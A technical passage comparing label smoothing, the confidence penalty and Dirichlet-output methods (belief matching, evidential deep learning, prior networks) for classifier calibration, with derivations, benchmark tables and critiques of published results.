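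Strong smoothing came close to the human answers when people disagreed most. On the most ambiguous third of the pairs, an ε of 0.5 gave a divergence of 0.143, compared with 0.167 for training on the full labels. But on the clearest third it gave 0.265, compared with 0.121. With a single prior for all inputs, a better fit on one group means a worse fit on the other.

Kohli then kept only 3, 5 or 10 labels per training pair and smoothed the counts by taking the posterior mean under a symmetric Dirichlet prior. Suppose two of three annotators choose "implies" and one chooses "neither". The raw shares are 0.667, 0.333 and 0. With α = 1/3 they become 0.583, 0.333 and 0.083, and with α = 1 they become 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. The table compares the predictions of models trained on these labels with the answers of all 100 annotators.

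| Labels per pair | Prior | KL divergence | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | 0.160 | 0.552 |
| 3 | α = 1/3 | 0.159 | 0.575 |
| 3 | α = 1 | 0.209 | 0.525 |
| 5 | none | 0.152 | 0.595 |
| 5 | α = 1/3 | 0.149 | 0.600 |
| 5 | α = 1 | 0.176 | 0.583 |
| 10 | none | 0.150 | 0.594 |
| 10 | α = 1/3 | 0.137 | 0.617 |
| 10 | α = 1 | 0.145 | 0.608 |
| 100 | none | 0.136 | 0.640 |

The weakest prior Kohli tried, α = 1/3, worked best at every number of labels. With ten labels, it brought the divergence almost to its level with a hundred labels. This improvement over raw counts was statistically significant, but the gain in entropy correlation was not. The stronger prior, α = 1, did more harm than good with three or five labels, where it made up half and three eighths of the training label, respectively.

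The even vector's share of these labels is Kα/(N + Kα), where N is the number of annotators. For α = 1/3, the share falls from 25% with three annotators to 9% with ten, so this prior does fade as labels accumulate. The experiment used only one random initialisation, with five random selections of annotators. Kohli also cautions that the smoothed labels may have helped partly because giving every class a non-zero target regularises training, and not only because they estimate the human answers more accurately.

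## The view that smoothing and confidence penalties are interchangeable

In the Dirichlet derivation, label smoothing follows from one particular prior. Several researchers instead see it as one of many interchangeable ways to raise the entropy of a network's predictions. The usual alternative is the confidence penalty, which acts on the predictions and leaves the labels unchanged. For a network that memorises a training set with one label per input, the two methods have the same solution at suitable strengths. They also give similar accuracy after tuning. However, they correspond to different priors, and the probabilities they produce can differ greatly.

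### An entropy bonus from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Its policy is a probability distribution over actions. A policy that becomes certain too early stops trying alternatives, so researchers often add a bonus for entropy to the training objective, as Ronald Williams and Jing Peng did in 1991. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tested the same idea on large supervised networks. Their confidence penalty subtracts c times the entropy of the prediction from the loss. For an example with label y, the loss is

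−ln p_y − c H(p)

For the cat photograph with class probabilities (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), the cross-entropy is 0.408 and the entropy is 0.832, so the loss with a confidence penalty of c = 0.1 is 0.325.

A reinforcement learning policy needs the entropy bonus early, while it is exploring, but a classifier should learn quickly at first and needs regularisation near the end, when it starts to overfit. Pereyra and colleagues therefore suggested raising c during training, or applying the penalty only when the entropy falls below a threshold. In early trials the threshold sped up training, but it added another setting to tune, and most of their experiments use the plain penalty.

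### One divergence in two directions

The entropy of a prediction is ln K − KL(p‖u), where u is the even vector. Subtracting c H(p) is therefore the same as adding c KL(p‖u), apart from a constant. Dividing the label-smoothing loss by 1 − ε puts it in a similar form, with b = ε/(1 − ε):

Label smoothing: −ln p_y + b KL(u‖p)

Confidence penalty: −ln p_y + c KL(p‖u)

Pereyra and colleagues pointed out this relationship, but their printed formula for label smoothing has a minus sign before the divergence. Minimising that formula would push predictions away from the even vector, so the sign has to be a plus. Their formula for the threshold version has the same mistake.

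The slopes of the two divergences with respect to logit k are

KL(u‖p): pₖ − 1/K

KL(p‖u): pₖ (ln pₖ + H(p))

The table gives both divergences for ten classes, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other nine. The last two columns are the slopes for the top logit. A positive slope means training lowers the logit.

| Top probability | KL(u‖p) | KL(p‖u) | Slope of KL(u‖p) | Slope of KL(p‖u) |
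|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.400 | 0.549 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.800 | 0.396 |
| 0.99 | 3.82 | 2.22 | 0.890 | 0.067 |
| 0.999 | 5.89 | 2.29 | 0.899 | 0.009 |
| 1 (limit) | infinite | 2.30 | 0.900 | 0 |

At moderate confidence, the confidence penalty has the larger divergence and the steeper slope. The two divergences are equal at a top probability of 0.9. Above that, the divergence for label smoothing keeps growing, while the one for the confidence penalty levels off at ln 10. The slope of the confidence penalty is almost zero near certainty, where overconfidence is worst.

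The methods also treat the wrong classes differently. For the cat photograph, the slopes of KL(u‖p) are 0.332 for cat, −0.089 for dog and −0.243 for fox, so label smoothing raises the fox logit almost three times as fast as the dog logit. The slopes of KL(p‖u) are 0.283, −0.141 and −0.142, so the confidence penalty raises the dog and fox logits at about the same rate, because the factor pₖ weakens its effect on unlikely classes.

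Liu, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2021), in *The Devil is in the Margin*, argue that both methods approximate the same linear penalty on the distances between the largest logit and the others. They prove that KL(u‖p) stays within ln K of the average distance. In the 0.999 row, the average distance is 8.19 and KL(u‖p) is 5.89. The confidence penalty can't have such a bound, because KL(p‖u) never exceeds ln K while the distances can grow without limit. The proof therefore covers only label smoothing, and the argument for the confidence penalty is an analogy, although both penalties are smallest when all logits are equal.

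The theory of Beck and colleagues has the same limitation. They show that for two classes label smoothing equals cross-entropy plus ln(2 + 2 cosh t), where t is the logit gap in favour of the correct class. This function is convex and grows almost linearly when t is large. The confidence penalty is bounded and not constant, so it cannot be convex in t, and their results for convex penalties do not apply to it.

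### Matching the strengths

With one label per input, a network flexible enough to fit every example separately reaches the point where all the slopes of the loss are zero. Under the confidence penalty, this condition for a wrong class k is

pₖ + c pₖ (ln pₖ + H(p)) = 0, so ln pₖ + H(p) = −1/c

The right-hand side is the same for every wrong class, so all wrong classes end up with equal probabilities, as they do under label smoothing. For the labelled class the condition is

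p_y − 1 + c p_y (ln p_y + H(p)) = 0, so ln p_y + H(p) = (1 − p_y)/(c p_y)

Subtracting the first result from the second gives the logit gap between the labelled class and any other:

ln p_y − ln pₖ = 1/(c p_y)

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, label smoothing gives p_y = 0.91 and a logit gap of 4.51. The confidence penalty has the same solution when c = 1/(0.91 × 4.51) ≈ 0.24. Every ε between 0 and 1 has a matching c, but its value depends on the number of classes. For ε = 0.1, the matching c is 0.32 with three classes, 0.12 with a thousand and 0.09 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

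We therefore cannot tell from the final predictions on such a training set which method produced them, but training can still proceed differently under the two methods. Suppose a ten-class network already gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 when a practitioner switches on either method, with their strengths matched. The slope for the top logit is 0.099 with label smoothing and 0.0012 with the confidence penalty, so label smoothing initially reduces the excess confidence about 80 times as fast.

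Even the final predictions differ when one input has several labels. Suppose again that 90 of 100 people call an animal a cat and 10 call it a dog. Both methods below use strengths that would give a single undisputed label a probability of 0.933.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.843 | 0.123 | 0.033 |
| Confidence penalty, c = 0.32 | 0.809 | 0.166 | 0.025 |

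Compared with label smoothing, the confidence penalty moves more probability to dog, which some people chose, and less to fox, which nobody did.

### An entropic prior

The MAP reasoning that leads from a Dirichlet prior to label smoothing also works for the confidence penalty, with a different prior. Reversing the sign of its loss and exponentiating gives p_y × exp(c H(p)). The first factor is the likelihood, so the prior density is proportional to

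exp(c H(p)) = Πₖ pₖ^(−c pₖ)

In a Dirichlet density, the exponent of each probability is a fixed number, αₖ − 1. In the confidence penalty's prior, the exponent changes with the probability itself, so no choice of concentration parameters can reproduce it. Statisticians call priors of this kind entropic priors.

The two priors diverge near certainty. With ten classes and matched strengths, the Dirichlet density at the uniform probability vector is 1.9 times its value at a top probability of 0.999, and this ratio grows without limit as the top probability approaches one. Under the entropic prior, the ratio is 1.75 both at 0.999 and at certainty. A Bayesian who holds the entropic prior therefore considers a fully certain prediction only slightly less plausible than a uniform one.

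Brand (1998) worked out MAP estimation for a prior of this type in *Structure discovery in conditional probability distributions via an entropic prior*, and *Neural Computation* published the work in 1999. His prior has the opposite sign. It is proportional to exp(−H(p)) and favours low-entropy predictions, because he wanted to drive a model's unneeded parameters to zero. He contrasted it with a Dirichlet prior with α above 1, which moves the MAP estimate towards weaker odds. His companion paper, *Pattern discovery via entropy minimization* (1998), covers both signs with a prior proportional to exp(−Z H(p)), where Z = 1 favours structure, Z = 0 gives maximum likelihood and Z = −1 favours high entropy. The confidence penalty is the case Z = −c, and Brand's equation for the MAP estimate then yields the same logit gap, 1/(c p_y).

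The entropic prior is less convenient than the Dirichlet because it is not conjugate. After Nₖ observations of each class, the posterior is proportional to the product of the pₖ raised to the powers Nₖ − c pₖ, which is neither a Dirichlet nor an entropic prior. Hoffman (2010), in *Approximate Maximum A Posteriori Inference with Entropic Priors*, notes that the MAP estimate therefore has no simple formula, and he proposes an iterative approximation. Brand's method is also iterative; it uses the Lambert W function and typically converges in two to five steps. Training a neural network does not require such a formula, because gradient descent uses only gradients.

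The confidence penalty is closer to an older entropic prior, which Brand traces to John Skilling and Carlos Rodriguez. That prior decreases exponentially with the KL divergence from a reference model, and it includes a factor that makes it independent of the choice of coordinates. It is exactly the prior behind the confidence penalty when the reference is the even vector and that factor is left out. *Entropic Priors* (2003) derives a prior that increases with entropy and also includes the coordinate factor. In one version, the exponent grows with the number of observations, so the preference for high entropy becomes overwhelming in large samples. The paper then treats the exponent as unknown and averages over it. The confidence penalty has a similar weakness because training applies it once per example, so its influence fades no more than that of label smoothing as the data grows.

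### Six benchmarks

Pereyra and colleagues compared the two methods on image classification, language modelling, translation and speech recognition. They kept each model's existing settings and tuned only the strength of the regulariser. The baselines for the first five tasks include dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Lower scores are better on every measure except BLEU.

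| Task | Measure | Baseline | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | error, % | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10 images | error, % | 7.04 | 6.89 | 6.77 |
| Penn Treebank text | perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| English–German translation | BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |
| TIMIT speech | phoneme error, % | 23.2 | 21.6 | 22.0 |
| Wall Street Journal speech | word error, % | 14.2 | 11.3 | 12.7 |

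Both methods helped on nearly every task, but most of the differences between them are small. On MNIST, the methods differ by 0.06 points, which is also the standard error of each result. The TIMIT and translation results also overlap. Only two differences are large, and they favor different methods. The confidence penalty did better on Penn Treebank, and label smoothing did better on Wall Street Journal speech. The CIFAR-10 results come from training without data augmentation (random changes to the images). With augmentation, neither the confidence penalty nor dropout helped.

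A third method, which smooths towards the frequency of each output instead of the uniform distribution, did slightly better than ordinary label smoothing on all three tasks where Pereyra and colleagues report it. It reached a perplexity of 76.3, a BLEU score of 23.57 and a word error rate of 11.0%. The choice of target can therefore matter as much as the direction of the divergence.

The best strengths for the two methods were far from matched. On both image tasks the best ε was 0.1, which gives a memorised label a probability of 0.91. The best c was 1.0 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10, which give probabilities of 0.48 and 0.9996 by the formula for the logit gap. If the methods were interchangeable at matched strengths, their best settings should have given similar probabilities. But the differences in error were so small that chance may have strongly affected which settings came out best.

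In the language-modelling experiment, the best c was 2.0. With Penn Treebank's vocabulary of 10,000 words, minimising the published loss at that value would give a memorised word a probability of only 0.07. In a context where 20 words are equally likely, the prediction that minimises this loss has a perplexity of 168, compared with 20 for the true distribution. It is hard to see how a network trained this way could reach a test perplexity of 74.7. The experiment may have scaled the entropy term differently from the formula, so it is safer to check the scale before reusing this value of c.

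### A family of regularisers

Meister, Salesky and Cotterell (2020), in *Generalized Entropy Regularization*, make the strongest case for interchangeability. The subtitle of their paper is *There's Nothing Special about Label Smoothing*. They define a family of divergences that runs continuously from the confidence penalty to label smoothing. With s for the position in the family (they call it α), the divergence is

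J_s = [H((1 − s)u + s p) − (1 − s) H(u) − s H(p)] / (s(1 − s))

The formula mixes the prediction with the even vector and measures how much the entropy of the mixture exceeds the weighted average of their entropies. As s approaches 0, J_s becomes KL(p‖u), and as s approaches 1 it becomes KL(u‖p). For s between 0 and 1, J_s can fall outside the range between these two limits. For example, with ten classes and a top probability of 0.999, J_s is 2.29 at s = 0, 2.09 at s = ½ and 5.89 at s = 1.

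Meister and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons had not tuned the confidence penalty properly. For translation, Pereyra and colleagues had tried only three values of c. Meister and colleagues searched over s and the weight of the divergence, then searched the weight more finely at the two endpoints of s. The table shows BLEU scores on test data. The first four rows use Transformers, the standard design for language tasks, and the last uses a convolutional network.

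| Translation task | No regulariser | ε = 0.1 | Tuned label smoothing | Tuned confidence penalty | Best of family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English, WMT | 31.1 | 31.3 | 31.7 | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| German–English, IWSLT | 35.7 | 36.9 | 37.2 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| French–English, TED talks | 35.2 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 37.4 | 37.6 |
| Japanese–English, TED talks | 13.8 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| German–English, convolutional | 33.2 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 34.7 | 34.8 |

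Neither label smoothing nor the confidence penalty scores consistently higher, and the largest gap between them is 0.3 points. Tuning the strength of label smoothing gained 0.3 to 1.0 points over the customary ε of 0.1, so the strength mattered more than the choice of method. On a summarisation task, both methods raised the score from 40.5 to 40.9.

In a later paper, however, label smoothing beat the confidence penalty on all six translation tasks. *LABO* (Lu, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) used both methods as baselines for a new one, and five of the gaps between them were 0.1 to 0.6 points. On the sixth task, WMT German–English, label smoothing scored 31.9 and the confidence penalty 30.4, a gap of 1.5 points, whereas Meister and colleagues found a gap of 0.1 on the same task. Lu and colleagues describe no search over c in their translation experiments, so poor tuning is a plausible explanation,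 though other training differences could have contributed.

### Whether entropy explains the gains

Meister and colleagues propose that the regularisers work because they raise entropy, and that the particular regulariser hardly matters. Across their German–English models, BLEU first rose and then fell as entropy increased. The normalised mutual information with BLEU, which is zero for unrelated quantities, was about 0.25 for the model's entropy and 0.05 for s. They suggest tuning a model to reach a certain entropy.

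A value of 0.25 leaves much of the variation in BLEU unexplained, and the paper's own statistical test rejected the hypothesis that s is irrelevant once entropy is known. Models near the label-smoothing end began to deteriorate at lower entropies than models near the confidence-penalty end. The best models in the table also had very different entropies. The tuned IWSLT Transformers had 40% of the maximum possible entropy with label smoothing and 81% with the confidence penalty.

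The fitted solutions predict a gap of about this size. The tuned weights were 0.50 for label smoothing (an ε of one third) and 0.76 for the confidence penalty. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a network that had memorised its labels would give the correct token a probability of 0.67 under label smoothing and 0.17 under the confidence penalty, with relative entropies of 0.40 and 0.88. The two models translate about equally well, but the label-smoothed one is roughly four times as confident. No single entropy is best for both methods, so a practitioner who switches between them cannot reuse the same entropy target.

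The confidence penalty did have a practical advantage in tuning. Meister and colleagues found that a much wider range of weights came within 0.4 BLEU points of the best model near the confidence-penalty end of the family, so a rough search is more likely to find a good setting there.

### Zero probabilities

A language model should ideally give zero probability to a word that cannot come next. Meister and colleagues object that label smoothing prevents this, because KL(u‖p) is infinite if any word has zero probability. Every other regularizer in their family stays finite, which is partly why they recommend the confidence penalty or another alternative for language generation.

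The mathematics is correct, but it matters less in practice than it seems to. With finite logits, softmax never outputs an exact zero, whatever the regulariser. Zero is also never optimal under the confidence penalty. Moving a tiny probability δ to an impossible word raises the cross-entropy by an amount proportional to δ, but the entropy term lowers the loss by about c δ ln(1/δ), which is larger when δ is small enough. The fitted solution therefore gives every wrong word the same positive probability, as label smoothing does.

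The methods differ in how strongly they raise very small probabilities during training. Label smoothing raises the logit of an almost impossible word at a nearly constant rate, while the confidence penalty raises it less as the word's probability shrinks. Meister and colleagues compared models with almost identical entropies and counted the words below two probability thresholds. Under label smoothing, 38% of words fell below e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005), compared with 54% under the confidence penalty. Below e⁻¹⁵ (about 0.0000003), the figures were 0.0% and 0.7%. The confidence penalty therefore allows smaller probabilities, but very few words come close to zero under either method. The experiment did not test whether those few words were the impossible ones.

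### The information-bottleneck account

Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, connects both methods to the information bottleneck, a theory of compression. Let X be the input, Y the label and G a guess drawn at random from the predicted class probabilities. The goal is to maximize the information G carries about Y, written I(G;Y), for a given limit on the information it carries about X, written I(X;G). Information here means mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from learning another.

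The variational information bottleneck is a standard method for doing this with neural networks. Kudo shows that reversing the KL divergence turns label smoothing into the confidence penalty, and that exchanging the order of a logarithm and an average then turns the confidence penalty into the variational bottleneck. The second change also requires a learned step from guess to answer. Label smoothing and the confidence penalty use the guess itself as the answer, and with that fixed rule the variational loss would be infinite for any prediction that is less than certain.

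Kudo's main theorem assumes that the network can fit any prediction and that no input has conflicting labels. Under these assumptions, label smoothing solves the bottleneck problem exactly, and varying ε from 0 to 1 produces every useful level of compression. The proof works because the fitted prediction depends only on the label, so the guess contains no information about the input beyond what the label contains. For ten equally common classes, I(X;G), the information the guess contains about the input, falls from 2.30 at ε = 0 to 1.80 at ε = 0.1. Kudo trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on a set of flower photographs with ten values of ε, and their results all fell on the predicted line.

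The same proof covers the confidence penalty, because its fitted prediction also depends only on the label. The confidence penalty compresses more directly than label smoothing does, because when the average prediction is uniform, I(X;G) equals the average of KL(p‖u), the quantity the penalty adds to the loss. The theorem therefore supports interchangeability, but it does not explain why either method improves accuracy. Kudo notes that a useless method can also satisfy it, such as one that outputs the correct label some of the time and a constant otherwise.

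The result fails when labels conflict. Kudo optimised the bottleneck objective directly on CIFAR-10H, which has labels from many people for each of its 10,000 images. Some of the solutions kept more information about the label than label smoothing did for the same amount of information about the input. Kudo suggests this is probably because the even vector ignores similarities between classes. In the disputed cat example, the confidence penalty preserved more of the evidence for dog over fox, but Kudo did not test whether the penalty comes closer to the optimum.

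Kudo also checked whether compression of the output also occurs inside the network. He trained networks to classify CIFAR-10 images with irrelevant handwritten digits pasted over them, then trained a second classifier to identify the digit from each network's last hidden layer. Label smoothing made the digit much harder to recover but did not significantly improve accuracy on the images. The experiment did not include the confidence penalty.

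### Rankings and probabilities

Most of the evidence for interchangeability comes from measures that depend on which answer ranks first. Accuracy uses only the top class, and translation systems usually search for a high-probability sentence. Meister and colleagues also generated translations by drawing each word at random from the predicted probabilities. The table shows validation BLEU for convolutional German–English models trained with regularizers from across their family, grouped by entropy as a share of the maximum.

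| Relative entropy | Search over five candidates | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 34.3 | 26.0 |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | 35.0 | 15.2 |
| 0.45 to 0.6 | 35.1 | 11.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 34.9 | 5.1 |
| Above 0.75 | 34.6 | 1.5 |

The scores stay within 0.8 points of each other with search, but with random sampling they drop sharply as entropy rises. The tuned convolutional models had relative entropies of 0.42 with label smoothing and 0.79 with the confidence penalty. These two models are equally good under search, but they fall into entropy groups that scored 15.2 and 1.5 under sampling. Meister and colleagues point out that a lower sampling temperature might reverse this drop.

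A practitioner who needs only the top answer can use either label smoothing or a confidence penalty, as long as they tune the strength of each separately. The choice matters more when a system samples from the probabilities, compares them with a threshold or learns from conflicting labels. In those cases, equal accuracy is not enough to show that one method can replace the other.

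## The view that a network should output a whole Dirichlet distribution

With label smoothing or a confidence penalty, a classifier still outputs one vector of class probabilities for each input. Some researchers consider this too little because the vector does not show how much evidence supports it, so they train networks to output a Dirichlet distribution over all possible vectors. The mean is the prediction, and the spread is meant to show how little evidence supports it. In the simplest version, the mean has the same training target as in label smoothing. The spread helps detect unfamiliar inputs, but on familiar ones it depends mainly on a setting the practitioner chooses.

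### What one vector leaves out

Suppose a forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5. She may have tossed the coin thousands of times, or she may know nothing about it. A Dirichlet distribution for two classes can represent the difference. Dir(1000, 1000) and Dir(1, 1) both have the mean (0.5, 0.5), but the standard deviation of the heads probability is 0.011 for the first and 0.289 for the second. If the next ten tosses all land heads, the experienced forecaster's probability rises to 0.502 and the ignorant one's to 0.917.

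Uncertainty from the coin's randomness is aleatoric, and uncertainty from limited knowledge of the coin is epistemic. More tosses reduce only the epistemic part. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, are among the main critics of Dirichlet outputs, but they accept this distinction as a reason for wanting them.

Ulmer gives formulas for both parts. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the mean prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the vectors under the Dirichlet:

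Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) (ψ(α₀ + 1) − ψ(αₖ + 1))

Here α₀ is the sum of the αₖ, and ψ is the digamma function, the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function (which extends factorials to non-whole numbers). The remainder is the mutual information between the label and the class probabilities, which many researchers use as the epistemic part. The total is 0.693 for both forecasters, but the mutual information is 0.193 for the ignorant forecaster and 0.00025 for the experienced one.

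### How belief matching works

Joo, Chung and Seo (2020) proposed belief matching in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*. As in Zhang and Sabuncu's derivation, each input has its own Dirichlet prior, but the network learns to output the whole posterior instead of its peak.

The network needs no new layers, because exponentiating its logits gives the concentration parameters, αₖ = exp(zₖ). The mean for class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. This is the softmax formula, so an ordinary classifier with the same logits gives the same class probabilities, but softmax discards α₀. For the cat photograph with logits (2, 1, 0), the parameters are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the standard deviation of the cat probability is 0.136. Adding 3 to every logit multiplies the parameters by about 20, which leaves the mean unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to 0.032.

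Let q be the Dirichlet that the network outputs for an input with label y. The training loss has two terms:

E[−ln p_y] + κ KL(q‖Dir(1, …, 1))

The expectation is over vectors p drawn from q, and κ sets the weight of the prior. (Joo and colleagues write λ.) Both terms have exact formulas, so training does not require sampling:

E[−ln p_y] = ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y)

KL(q‖Dir(1, …, 1)) = ln Γ(α₀) − Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(K) + Σₖ (αₖ − 1)(ψ(αₖ) − ψ(α₀))

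For whole numbers, a difference of digammas is a sum of fractions. If the network outputs Dir(2, 1, 1) for a cat, the label term is ψ(4) − ψ(2) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833. The cross-entropy of the mean prediction is lower, at 0.693, because the label term also penalizes spread. For Dir(20, 10, 10), which has the same mean but less spread, the label term falls to 0.706. The KL term moves in the opposite direction, increasing from 0.265 for Dir(2, 1, 1) as the distribution narrows.

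Up to a constant, the two terms add up to κ times the KL divergence from q to a Dirichlet with parameter 1 + 1/κ for the labelled class and 1 for every other class, so the loss is lowest when the network outputs exactly that distribution. For ten classes and κ = 0.01, the parameters are 101 for the labelled class and 1 for the other nine, which gives the labelled class a mean probability of 101/110 = 0.918. Label smoothing with ε = 1/11 uses the same mean as its target.

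In general the matching strength is ε = Kκ/(1 + Kκ), so the same κ smooths much more when there are more classes:

| K | κ | α for the labelled class | α₀ | Mean for the labelled class | Matching ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 101 | 110 | 0.918 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 101 | 200 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,001 | 2,000 | 0.501 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 10,001 | 11,000 | 0.909 | 0.091 |

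A weak prior with κ pseudo-counts per class would give the same mean without weighting the KL term. Joo and colleagues avoided it because the slope of the digamma function exceeds 10,000 at 0.01, which makes training unstable. Multiplying the trained parameters by κ recovers the posterior under that weak prior.

Belief matching therefore adds one number, α₀, to what label smoothing provides. For inputs like those in the training set, the target for α₀ is K + 1/κ, which is 110 for every image in the ten-class example, clear or blurred.

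### Repeated labels

Joo and colleagues note that, unlike label smoothing, their Bayesian target gives the prior less weight as an input gets more labels. With the prior Dir(1, 1, 1) and the photograph that 90 people call a cat and 10 call a dog, one cat label gives Dir(2, 1, 1), and all 100 labels give Dir(91, 11, 1). The total α₀ rises from 4 to 103, and the prior's share of the mean falls from 75% to 3%.

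The training loss, however, lacks this property because it applies the KL term to every labelled example. Suppose each of the 100 answers enters training as a separate example with κ = 1. The loss is linear in the labels, so the 100 labels have the same optimum as one label equal to their average, (0.9, 0.1, 0). That optimum is Dir(1.9, 1.1, 1), with α₀ still 4 and mean (0.475, 0.275, 0.25). Applying the KL term once per photograph would restore the Bayesian answer. Repeating the term made little difference to the published experiments, which used data sets with one label for nearly every image.

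### Accuracy and calibration against softmax

Joo and colleagues compared belief matching with ordinary softmax training on the CIFAR image sets and on ImageNet. The table shows error rates in percent. The CIFAR figures are averages of five runs, and the ImageNet figures come from one run each.

| Network | Data | Softmax | Belief matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 6.13 | 5.93 |
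| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 26.44 | 24.19 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 5.76 | 5.59 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 25.00 | 23.86 |
| ResNeXt-50 | ImageNet | 22.23 | 22.03 |
| ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | 20.72 | 20.23 |

Belief matching improved calibration more than accuracy. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, expected calibration error was 3.82% with softmax and 1.66% with belief matching. On CIFAR-100, it was 13.48% and 4.25%. An ensemble of five softmax networks did slightly better, at 1.04% on CIFAR-10 and 3.54% on CIFAR-100, but needed five times the computation.

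These results do not show that the Dirichlet output caused the improvement, because the experiments had no label-smoothing baseline. When Joo and colleagues trained ResNet-50 without the KL term, and so without the prior, the error on CIFAR-100 was 24.69%. About three quarters of the gain over softmax therefore depended on the prior, and label smoothing can reproduce the prior's effect on the mean. Joo and colleagues also left out temperature scaling because, they said, it often needs extra data, but they could have used the 10,000 CIFAR images they had set aside for choosing settings.

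The test of belief matching on unfamiliar images did not use the Dirichlet's spread either. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-100, showed them photographs of house numbers, and measured the entropy of the mean prediction. Entropy was high for many house numbers after belief matching, but often low after softmax training. Since this measure does not depend on α₀, which controls the spread, an ordinary classifier with the same class probabilities would have had the same score.

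### Other ways to train a Dirichlet output

Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir proposed evidential deep learning in 2018, two years before belief matching. Its label term is the expected squared difference between p and the one-hot label. With mₖ for the mean αₖ/α₀, this is

Σₖ (yₖ − mₖ)² + Σₖ mₖ(1 − mₖ)/(α₀ + 1)

The second sum is the variance of the class probabilities, so this loss also penalizes spread. In this method, αₖ − 1 is the evidence for class k, and K/α₀ is the uncertainty mass. If all the evidence supports one class, the Dirichlet's mean is a one-hot vector smoothed with ε equal to the uncertainty mass. In the ten-class belief-matching example, the uncertainty mass at the optimum is 1/11, which equals the matching ε.

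The KL term in evidential deep learning pulls the predicted Dirichlet towards Dir(1, …, 1), as in belief matching. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that most implementations first reset the correct class's parameter to 1, so the term penalises only evidence for wrong classes. The penalty's weight rises over the first ten epochs.

Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales's prior networks, also from 2018, train on both labelled and out-of-distribution images. For labelled images, the target is a Dirichlet with 100 to 1,000 added to the parameter of the correct class. For out-of-distribution images, which differ from anything the classifier should recognise, the target is Dir(1, …, 1). The original version measures the divergence from target to prediction. When labels conflict, the target becomes a mixture with peaks near several corners, and a single Dirichlet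 must spread out to cover them. Malinin and Gales removed this problem in 2019 by reversing the divergence.

*Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification* (Lin, Watson and colleagues, 2023) keeps ordinary softmax outputs but uses models that give several predictions per input, such as an ensemble. It fits a Dirichlet to those predictions and penalises the fitted distribution's divergence from a Dirichlet prior. The prior can be uniform or come from another model, such as a random forest. This method is called function-space variational inference because it places the prior on predictions instead of weights.

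| Method | Pull on labelled training inputs | Pull on other inputs | Out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | Dir(1, …, 1), with weight κ | none | not needed |
| Evidential deep learning | Dir(1, …, 1), usually for wrong classes only | none | not needed |
| Prior networks | a narrow Dirichlet at the correct class | Dir(1, …, 1) | needed |
| Function-space inference | a chosen Dirichlet prior | the same prior, if included | optional |

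Lin and colleagues trained models on upright handwritten digits and tested them on rotated ones. The prior left the error rate unchanged but improved the log loss as the rotation increased, even when the penalty applied only to the training images. Applying the penalty to rotated images too improved the log loss further. On CIFAR-10, the prior often helped with corrupted images but made results slightly worse on clean ones. On CIFAR-100, it helped only when the corruption was strong, because a uniform prior regularises more heavily when there are more classes.

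### Why training cannot reveal the spread

Proper scores work for class probabilities because labels are samples from the true probabilities. Bengs and colleagues point out that there are no such samples for learning the Dirichlet's spread. Each input has one true vector of class probabilities, which nobody observes, so training has no sample of vectors to fit a distribution to.

Without a prior, the loss is always lowest when all the density sits at a single point, because the label term penalizes spread, as the example with Dir(2, 1, 1) showed. After three heads in four tosses, the best prediction is complete certainty that the heads probability is 0.75.

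A prior prevents this collapse but then determines the spread itself. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved an exact result for a large group of methods. It includes belief matching and, on labelled inputs, the 2019 version of prior networks, which turn out to have equivalent losses. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the optimal output is

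αₖ = 1 + ηₖ/κ

where ηₖ is the true probability of class k for that input. The size of the data set does not appear in the formula. The table applies it to a fair coin, whose true entropy is 0.693.

| κ | Optimal output | Standard deviation of heads probability | Aleatoric part | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dir(1.5, 1.5) | 0.250 | 0.553 | 0.140 |
| 0.1 | Dir(6, 6) | 0.139 | 0.653 | 0.040 |
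| 0.01 | Dir(51, 51) | 0.049 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

These values are the same after ten tosses with five heads as after a million tosses with half a million heads. The epistemic part should nearly vanish after a million tosses, and the aleatoric part should not depend on κ.

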